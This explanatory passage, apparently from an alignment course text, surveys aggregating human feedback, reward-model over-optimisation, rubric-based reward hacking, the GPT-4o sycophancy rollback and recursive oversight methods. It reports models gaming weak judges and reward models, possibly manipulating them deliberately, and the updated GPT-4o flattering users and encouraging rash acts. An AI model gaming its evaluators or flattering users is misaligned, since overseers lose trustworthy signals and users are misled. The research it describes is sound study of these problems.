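The symbol Φ stands for the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, much as the logistic function does. If two answers have averages 1 point apart and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives the better one a 92 per cent chance of being picked. If each has a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to 64 per cent. A close vote can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that people differ widely about them.

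The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters were asked to pick the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the data for the reward model did not show which instruction they had been given. When the researchers trained on each half separately, the answers accounted for 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in predicted scores. This fell to 53 per cent when they combined the halves, a sign that something outside the answers was affecting the raters' choices.

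Combining the data also caused a practical problem. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, a conventional reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 per cent of the time. The researchers then used the new models to score each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, so that an answer with a wide range lost points. The error rate fell to 20 per cent with one version and 13 per cent with another. Accuracy in judging helpfulness also fell, by about two percentage points.

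This is good evidence that a reward model can detect conflicting instructions without being told about them. It is weaker evidence about people who disagree, because the experiment did not study them. The method also cannot show that the 40 have ten times as much at stake, because the choices don't contain that information. Scoring by the bottom of the range is one way of settling disagreements. It protects a minority from an answer it hates, but it can also let a small group block an answer that nearly everyone else wants.

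A method called jury learning predicts each person's judgement separately. Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Alignment*, describe using it to decide whether an online comment is toxic. A model learns how each person who labelled the training data tends to judge comments. Users then choose the size of a jury, such as twelve, and each group's share of the seats, and the model predicts how the jurors would vote. When people in a field test chose their own juries, 14 per cent of the verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier. Verdicts were most likely to change on divisive subjects such as racism. Shen and colleagues argue that whoever happens to label a dataset already serves as its jury.

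### Letting the group reject the summary

Written summaries of opinion have to settle disagreements too, but people can read the summary and object. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe a system built around such objections. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

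In a typical session, five people each privately write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, the members rank those, and then they choose between the original winner and the winning revision.

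In one experiment, one member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator. These mediators were trained and promised a generous bonus for every statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. In other experiments, members chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time.

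The sessions also changed people's minds, bringing groups closer to agreement. The gap between the shares of a group on either side of a question widened by about eight percentage points on average. Groups did not move closer to agreement when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

To check whether the statements neglected minorities, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the criticism stage evidently gave them more influence. Even so, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the discussions and the minority in only 20 to 26 per cent. The line shows only which side a statement leans towards, so a statement could have the right position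 on it and still omit the minority's best argument.

Members of the group can reject a statement by ranking another above it, and their criticisms affect the next draft. One draft always wins, but members also rate how strongly they endorse each one, so a winner that few people accept would be easy to spot. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, however, so if members are misinformed, the statement may be wrong.

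### Minority views in large summaries

Governments that consult the public may receive thousands of comments, and the people who wrote them often have no chance to rank draft summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well AI summarises opinions on this scale. The researchers collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five language models produced 750 summaries from different numbers of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for making policy.

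The researchers used these ratings to train a small AI judge, then used it to compare summaries by 18 language models. They found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority views. The order in which the models received the opinions also affected the results.

The reliability of this finding depends on the judge. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model. Its ranking of the five original models correlated with the human ranking at 0.70 overall but only 0.60 for representativeness, which was its weakest result and the one most relevant here. These ranking correlations are also rough because they cover only five models. The evidence for a bias is reasonably good, but the judge may not reliably identify which models are worst.

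The Habermas Machine's better record with minorities does not contradict this result. Its groups were tiny, participants could object, and the researchers measured which side a statement favoured, not whether it included each person's opinion. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the larger study when calling for ways to represent diverse opinions without reducing them to a false consensus.

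### Public input to a company's rules

AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted online for or against statements about how a chatbot should behave, and they could add their own. The researchers turned statements with broad support into a list of principles and trained a model on it. Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and was about as capable in language and mathematics. However, the researchers decided how to merge and reword the statements, and the participants did not vote on the finished list.

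OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's views with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good answer. A language model ranked the same answers by following the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the agreement may reflect the ranking model's own training on human preferences.

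OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the feedback and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. But a researcher cannot read all the feedback as the number of participants grows.

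OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and turned some down. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, so only OpenAI could reject the summary. That is defensible for proposals with risks that no participant could see, such as a rule that would allow large-scale political manipulation. It also means that the exercise was a consultation in which the company made the decisions.

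Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, built rubrics from the same participants' criteria. After cleaning, each request had about 15 criteria, many of them in conflict. Language models and human reviewers reduced these to a short rubric of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full list, one criterion was to discuss only the economic advantages, without moral or religious comment. Others were to include the relevant Islamic context and to assess the effects on gender equality. The short rubric requires the answer to mention gender equality, contrary to the economics-only criterion, and leaves out the Islamic context.

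In a follow-up study with 982 people, the full and short rubrics predicted preferences equally well. With either rubric, people preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons. When the researchers averaged people's rankings, the full rubric matched the crowd's order on 75 per cent of pairs and the short one on 76 per cent. Hitzig and colleagues say, however, that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives. Agreement with the average person is a poor test of whether a rubric has lost minority views, because removing those views hardly affects the average. OpenAI also published the full lists, so others can at least see which criteria the short rubrics omit.

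### Notes that need support from both sides

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, gives ordinary users much more power to reject a text. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate them, and X shows only the notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose letting AI write notes too, while only people rate them. The system predicts how user *u* will rate note *n* with the formula

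$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The first two terms stand for how generous raters are in general and how generous this user is. The last term measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, *i<sub>n</sub>*, is the note's helpfulness score. To get a high score, a note needs approval from people who usually disagree. If it is popular with only one side, the viewpoint term accounts for most of its good ratings and the helpfulness score stays low, however many people are on that side.

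This rule prevents a majority from getting a note shown by numbers alone, but it doesn't ensure that a minority's notes appear. A note that matters greatly to one group will not appear if others consider it unhelpful. If A and B in the opening example were notes and the two groups had opposing viewpoints, X might show neither.

Li and colleagues also suggest training the AI on predicted helpfulness scores, calculated from how different kinds of user would be likely to rate a note. They warn that the AI could learn to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate, or so inoffensive that they are bland. It could also write more notes than people have time to read and rate, which would leave raters with little power to reject them.

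X has since tested AI-written notes in practice. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13 per cent of an AI's notes were rated "helpful", compared with 18 per cent of those written by people. But only 1.1 per cent of the AI's notes were rated "not helpful", compared with 4.1 per cent of the human ones. The AI's notes may have been less divisive, but the rates are not directly comparable because the AI's notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which made any final verdict less likely.

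### One standard or several

Some decisions require a single standard. If a laboratory has money for only one research plan, its experts must choose one even if they disagree. Safety rules that varied with the user's values would let people pick whichever version allowed what they wanted. A single published standard is also easier for outsiders to examine and criticise. If people do agree with the Model Spec on about four rankings in five, one set of rules may suit most of them most of the time.

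The case for several standards is strongest where people can each have a different answer. The 60 could have A and the 40 could have B, so everyone would get the answer they prefer, which a vote can't achieve. Shen and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A model can set out the range of reasonable answers, which they call Overton pluralism, or it can answer from a perspective the user chooses, which they call steerable pluralism. If a user asked whether to sacrifice one person to save several, the first kind of model would explain what different schools of ethics recommend, and the second would give the answer of the user's preferred school. The first approach requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a model that tries to include them all may give a weak position as much space as a strong one. With the second approach, a model that answers on behalf of a group may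 reduce its members to a stereotype.

Developers could serve groups with different priorities by changing the weights on a shared set of criteria, without collecting all the feedback again. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 criteria and used AI feedback to estimate weights for the ones that mattered in their experiments. By changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments, they moved three models' answers in the intended political direction, even on topics left out of training. The change had little effect on how harmful the answers were. Gaebler and colleagues say their method does not determine which priorities a model should have.

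Hard-to-judge work gives developers another reason to keep people's judgements separate for as long as possible. If two of the three experts approve a research plan and the third objects, the third may be the only one who noticed that the plan cannot work. Reward models and NVIDIA's agreement filter both lose the reason for the objection, but developers who recorded who objected and why can ask the other two experts to look at the plan again.

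## How long can training follow the summary before it goes wrong?

A flawed feedback summary can improve a system's work for a while before it does harm. The simple reward model in the earlier example gave 3 points for a comparison group and 1 for length. Early in training, the system can raise its score most by adding comparison groups, so its plans improve. Once every plan has one, only extra length can raise the score, and the plans eventually get worse because the experts have to read through padding to find the science.

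Over-optimisation means continuing to train after higher scores from the summary have stopped meaning better work, as judged by the people whose feedback it summarises. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers can't tell when over-optimisation begins by watching the summary's scores, because those usually keep rising.

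### How quality rises and then falls

To find out when training starts to go wrong, somebody has to keep judging the work as training continues, and measuring small changes reliably takes a great many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of its choices to train smaller reward models, as if people had made them. They then pushed a language model towards answers that a small reward model scored highly, and used the gold model to measure whether those answers were really better.

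They did this in two ways: reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes *n* answers to a request and the developers keep the one with the highest score. This involves no training, but a larger *n* favours the reward model's mistakes much as longer training does.

The researchers also measured how far the output had moved from what the starting model would write. Their measure of distance, *d*, was the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the output becomes less like the starting model's. For best-of-*n* selection, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is about 1.2 for the best of 10 answers and about 2.4 for the best of 1,000.

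With best-of-n selection, the gold model's scores followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The starting model's quality is set to 0. The constant *a* is the initial rate of improvement, and *b* determines how quickly the improvement fades and reverses. Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 0.1, and the small reward model's own score rises by 1 for each unit of distance.

| Distance *d* | Learned score | True quality |
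|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

True quality rises until a distance of 5, then falls back to its starting level at 10. The learned score keeps rising and is twice as high at 10 as at 5, so anyone who saw only that score would think the system had improved throughout.

These numbers are only an illustration. Reaching a distance of 5 would require picking the best of about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues tested up to the best of 60,000, a distance of about 3.2. They had chosen their formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held up to 60,000.

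The best-fitting curve for reinforcement learning was *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*). It bends down more slowly, but reinforcement learning also moves a system much further from its starting point, so the two methods' distances aren't comparable. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal learned scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a system directly on recorded choices, with no separate reward model, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

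### Why more of the score can mean less quality

Random error explains part of the shortfall. The highest-scoring plan in a large batch is likely to be one that the reward model overrated. If random errors vary as much as true quality does, plans that score 4 points above the mean are only 2 points better on average. Quality therefore improves less than the scores suggest, but under the usual assumptions about random error, choosing higher-scoring plans would still never lower average quality.

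Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from output unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length still favours it in answers far longer than any it was trained on. They had seen this in other experiments, where trained systems wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

A third possibility is that a system deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could. Their design also leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want, because the gold model's choices are correct by definition. If people approve answers that only look good, as a later section discusses, true quality could peak earlier than it does on these curves.

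With larger reward models, training could go further before it went wrong. Larger language models did not over-optimise more than smaller ones, though the researchers tried only two sizes. Subtracting points as the system moves away from its starting point, a common precaution, worked no better in their experiments than stopping early.

### How much more feedback helps

More feedback also postpones the peak, but Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons gave better results, though the researchers found no clear rule for how much better.

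Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the highest true quality best-of-n selection could reach rose roughly in line with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln *M*), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the choices. A formula without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact rule is uncertain, but returns diminish quickly under both.

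Their theory also gives a limit on how far to optimise. The divergence that a reward model can support grows with the logarithm of the amount of feedback, *M*, so each doubling of the feedback adds the same small amount. Developers who optimise less than this give up some improvement, and those who optimise more risk making the output worse. Aouad and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used a model in place of people, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

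Both results concern feedback that developers collect before they start optimising. They could instead save part of their budget for feedback on the partly trained system's output. Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers divide the same amount of reinforcement learning into *k* rounds and train a new reward model on fresh feedback for each, true quality should end up higher by *b* · *d* · ln *k*. Going from two rounds to four would add as much as going from one to two. Gao and colleagues did not test the calculation, which assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same from round to round.

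### Going back to the expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, ran an experiment with several rounds of fresh feedback. They were interested in the same problem as in the opening case, a shortage of expert time. The loop has four steps:

1. Train the system on scores from an AI judge, whose standard is the feedback summary.
2. Have the expert score a sample of new output at regular intervals, and stop when those scores fall.
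3. Collect fresh written feedback from the expert on what the system now produces.
4. Update the summary with that feedback and resume training.

A stronger AI model stood in for human experts, writing a detailed critique of each piece of work and scoring it from 0 to 100. The AI judge was a copy of the model being trained, so it was much weaker than the expert model.

Ye and Benton tried two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, read a proposal for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The second task resembles the research plans in the opening case.

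To find out how much improvement was possible, they first trained each system directly on the expert's scores. This required on the order of 100,000 assessments and raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. They measured every other method by the performance gap recovered, which is the share of that improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised the story scores by 13 points would have recovered a third of the gap.

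They also trained each system on the weak judge's scores, without giving the judge any of the expert's feedback. The expert's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps. Even if training stopped near the peak, it recovered only 8 per cent of the gap for stories and 39 per cent for plans. Another baseline used the expert's feedback to improve the system's instructions instead of training it.

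| Method | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Improved instructions, no training | None | 25% |
| Weak judge without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Judge with rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert assessments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on written feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

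The multiples compare each method with direct training on the expert's scores.

#### Putting the feedback in the judge's instructions

Changing the judge's instructions is the less resource-intensive way to update it. The expert model wrote rubrics based on ten pieces of work, each with the expert's critique and the weak judge's marking. For stories, the researchers generated 20 candidate prompts and kept the three that produced the best agreement between the judge and the expert. They checked for over-optimisation after every 50 steps of training, using 100 fresh expert assessments.

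Rubrics helped a good deal with the stories, but almost all the improvement came before the second update, and later rubrics did not raise the expert's scores further. For research plans, the judge did no better with rubrics than without them. Complete examples of the expert's marking were mostly less useful than rubrics. For stories, however, giving the judge separate examples for each topic also recovered about 35 per cent of the gap.

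The experts would spend most of their time checking the summary. Ye and Benton needed ten marked stories to write a rubric, but 800 expert assessments to choose between the candidate rubrics. The three experts in the opening case, who can read ten plans a day between them, would need ten days for each check of 100 plans and 80 days to choose a rubric. Trying to pick more informative examples for the expert to review, such as those where the judge and the expert disagreed most, made no difference.

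#### Training the judge on the expert's critiques

Fine-tuning the judge, which means training it further, worked much better. Ye and Benton trained the judge to reproduce the expert's whole assessment, including the critique, the deliberation about the score and the score itself. These judges were robust enough that the researchers updated them at fixed intervals of between 250 and 800 steps, without waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

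In another version, the judge had the expert's critique as a hint while it marked a story. The researchers discarded any marking that mentioned the hint and trained the judge to produce the remaining markings without seeing the hint. Critiques recovered about 80 per cent of the gap, with or without scores. Human experts could therefore perhaps skip the scores, which may be harder to give consistently than critiques.

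A scorer trained only on the expert's numbers did far worse. It had as much data as the most successful version for stories, but over-optimisation set in within 200 steps of every update. Unlike a critique, a score of 62 doesn't show whether a story lost marks for clichés or for a confused plot. However, the successful scorer also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other produced a number immediately. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the expert's words and how much from the scorer's chance to reason.

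The researchers also tested whether it mattered which stories the expert had seen. They used judges from different rounds to train new systems from the beginning. The judges from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the judge from the first round, which had learned only from the untrained system's stories, did not. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, but the later judges agreed better after several hundred steps of training. This would be expected if quality falls because the output becomes unlike anything the judge has learned from.

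Fresh feedback was less clearly useful for research plans. Fine-tuning closed the whole gap, but further updates often barely improved the judge's agreement with the expert. Much of the benefit may have come from the large first batch of feedback.

That batch is the main obstacle to using the method with people. Training on a small number of critiques reduced the judge's agreement with the expert, so Ye and Benton recommend a large initial set. Even the version that used the least expert feedback on research plans began with 3,000 assessments, which would take the three experts 300 days. Direct training, with 100,000 assessments, would take them more than 27 years. The method therefore saves a lot of expert time, but it still needs far more than is available in the opening case.

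Using human experts might also give different results for reasons other than cost. Ye and Benton describe their AI expert as a simplification of real expert preferences. Human experts get tired and disagree with each other, which a single AI expert doesn't, although its scores did vary by 4 or 5 points when it marked the same story again. Ye and Benton studied only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and found that runs with identical data could over-optimise at quite different points. The results are good evidence that written feedback can achieve a lot, but the percentages are specific to these experiments.

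### Why agreement with the expert is not enough

Expert time would go further if developers could tell in advance how well a summary will hold up. Ye and Benton tracked how closely the judge's scores agreed with the expert's. For each request, they had the system write several answers and calculated each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the average for that request. They then correlated the judge's advantages with the expert's and averaged the result over requests:

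$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y\left[A_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{judge}}\right]}{\sigma(A_{\text{expert}})\,\sigma(A_{\text{judge}})}\right]$$

Here *x* is a request, *y* is an answer, the *A*s are advantages and *σ* is the standard deviation. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no linear relationship.

Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely roughly in proportion to its advantage. If the answers that the judge scores highly also tend to score highly with the expert, a small step of training should therefore raise the expert's average score. But this calculation covers only a small step. Suppose a system is equally likely to write any of five plans for a research goal.

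| Plan | Judge's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 |
| B | 2 | 50 |
| C | 3 | 60 |
| D | 4 | 70 |
| E | 5 | 45 |

The correlation is 0.39 and the expert's average is 53. A little training might shift the probabilities from 20 per cent each to 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 per cent, which would raise the expert's average to 53.6. But if training continued until the system wrote only plans like E, which has the judge's highest score, the average would fall to 45. The correlation was positive because the judge was right about the first four plans, even though it was wrong about plan E.

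Real training also produces plans that were not in the original sample. In Ye and Benton's runs, the correlation fell as training continued, and it fell faster with judges that were easier to over-optimise against. In some later rounds, the expert's scores fell while the correlation was still positive. This kind of approximation overwhelmingly predicted that the expert's scores would improve, even where they were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that quality may collapse more suddenly than it improves, for instance when a system becomes incoherent or writes far too much. In one run, the stories became enormously long and began switching between languages.

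The correlation is still useful for choosing between summaries that developers made in the same way. Rubrics that agreed better with the expert at the start usually led to better stories. But measuring the correlation cleanly took about 1,000 expert assessments, and a good result at the start couldn't replace further checks during training.

### Over-optimisation against rubrics

Several experiments in 2026 found that quality can rise and then fall when a model is trained on a rubric, even though people can see what a rubric rewards more easily than what a reward model does. A rubric needs a judge to apply it, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training goes wrong when it increases the part of the score that comes from bias.

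In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical and science questions, with a cheap AI judge applying the rubrics. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much also marked answers to a separate set of questions. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31 per cent after about 240 steps and then fell by about 3 points, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness would not explain these falls, because it would make the stronger judge's scores lower throughout training.

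Training goes wrong partly because weak judges give credit too easily. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked three leading AI models whether they agreed with the training judge's decisions to newly mark criteria as met. With a weak training judge, the share of these decisions that all three rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. The judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely mentioned a related subject. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges sometimes gave high marks for required information that was entirely missing.

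A stronger training judge helps considerably. Mahmoud and colleagues found that with one, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise. Even then, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many of the rubric's criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and longer answers can include more. Even a perfect judge would reward bad answers if the rubric left out what made them bad.

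The usual practice of adding up the marks can make this worse. If a drug trial plan is marked on ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is that it must not endanger patients, a dangerous plan that meets the other nine scores 90 per cent. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar effect in medical advice. Training made answers cover more points, but they became less appropriate than the untrained model's answers when judged on criteria written by doctors. The paper's proposed remedy is to group related criteria that an answer must meet together, so that easy points can't make up for failing an essential one. This improved appropriateness without reducing coverage, although in science the wording of the criteria also mattered.

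Shan and Shao describe the exploitation of rubrics as overfitting to one fixed set of criteria, and Yang and colleagues' remedy fits that description. At each training step, they removed a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria from the score, so that a trick that satisfied one criterion wouldn't earn a reward every time. In the science experiment with their largest model, removing half the criteria reduced the fall from the peak from 21.5 points to 16.4. The method requires almost no extra resources, but it mainly slows the decline rather than preventing it.

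Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without using another judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how likely the model was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods move closer together as the model learns to follow the rubric. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the three-model panel's scores peaked. Because this signal depends on the rubric, it probably can't show whether the rubric has left something out.

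These experiments measured quality mostly with stronger AI judges. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. But if the stronger judges share some of the training judge's biases, the real decline could be larger than measured.

### When user ratings pointed the wrong way

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of how this happened.

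OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and gives each a weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The new signal and the update's other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

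The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests before launch, though none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI put the users' ratings ahead of the experts' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

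OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

This is an unclear example of over-optimisation because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no curve of quality during training. But it does show that a summary can reflect real human feedback and still differ from what people would want on reflection. For example, if a user enjoys an answer that encourages a rash decision and clicks thumbs-up, the click enters the training data, but any regret about the decision a week later probably doesn't.

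The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching the problem, because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will do well in a test that counts them. The expert testers judged the model differently, so their doubts were more valuable than one would expect from so few people.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good. Expert judgement has a similar role in Ye and Benton's loop with rubrics, where training stops if the expert's scores clearly fall, however high the summary's scores are.

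## Can judgements on easy work be carried over to work no person can judge?

Ye and Benton could tell when training had gone wrong because they had an expert whose scores they trusted. No such expert exists for research plans that nobody understands. Developers might still work up to these plans from ones that people can judge, using AI systems that people have already checked to help them judge slightly harder work at each step. Alternatively, they could train a very capable system on the limited and partly mistaken judgements that people can give, and rely on it to generalise beyond them.

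### Building upward in steps

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, repeats the ordinary training procedure but gives the human judges better help each time. Developers first train a system on a task that people can judge unaided. That system then helps people judge the next system's work, for example by condensing long documents, supplying background or solving a small part of the problem. Developers use these assisted judgements to train a new reward model, then use that model to train the next system, which helps people judge the one after it.

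In one example, an AI runs experiments and writes a research paper. A second AI, trained to review papers, checks whether the first ran the experiments properly and reported the results accurately. In another example, an AI writes a fantasy novel, and assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each assistant's job has to be narrower and easier than the job it helps people judge. Most educated people could do any of the assistants' tasks for the novel, though few could write it.

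The method can fail if people divide up the judging badly. If no assistant checks whether a plan endangers patients, the next system may do anything in that respect. Leike and colleagues suggest having another AI look for gaps in the division. Mistakes may also accumulate, because a slightly unreliable assistant leads to slightly wrong judgements, which then train the next assistant. In 2018 they left open whether training could be made to correct such errors. If it could, they argued, developers could infer that every system in the chain was sound, much as a mathematician proves a statement for all whole numbers by showing that each case follows from the one before.

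Grounding also gets harder to maintain as the chain grows, because people do a smaller share of the judging. An expert who disagreed with the last reward model might have to search several layers of AI assistance for the source of the mistake.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a closely related method called iterated amplification, in which a system learns from a team made up of a person and several copies of the system. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, the copies answer those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the team's answer without the team. At first the copies answer at random, so the person is effectively working alone. Once the system has learned the simple answers, the team can answer slightly harder questions, and the system learns from those answers too.

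The method was tested on five kinds of puzzle. One was to work out where a number ends up after as many as 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. Anyone who can answer the question for 32 repetitions can answer it for 64 by asking it twice, starting the second time from the first answer. The system learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of outside examples showing how to split questions, instead of tens of millions of answers.

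But a hand-written program did the splitting, not a person. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world problems. The results show only that the training can be stable when a good way of splitting the problem already exists.

### Summarising a book in steps

Three years later, OpenAI tried the approach with people and a more natural task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarise whole novels. They split the work into a tree of smaller summaries, as in BlueDot Impact's example, so that people did not have to read each novel.

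Suppose a book has 120,000 words. A program cuts it into passages of 1,000 words, and the model summarises each passage in 100 words. It then summarises those summaries ten at a time, and finally summarises the results.

| Stage | What the model reads each time | Summaries written | Total length of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 1,000 words of the book | 120 | 12,000 words |
| Groups of ten | Ten summaries, 1,000 words | 12 | 1,200 words |
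| Whole book | Twelve summaries, 1,200 words | 1 | 100 words |

A person can check any of the 133 summaries by reading about 1,000 words. Checking all of them would take more reading than the book itself, so the method saves time only because people check a sample and a reward model learns from their choices. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. The tree also lets a reader trace an event in the final summary back to the passage it came from, as OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) points out.

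The researchers tested the finished system on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 5 just over 15 per cent of the time and a 6 just over 5 per cent of the time; human summaries averaged about 6. Its average rating was well below the human average, and many of its summaries read like lists of events.

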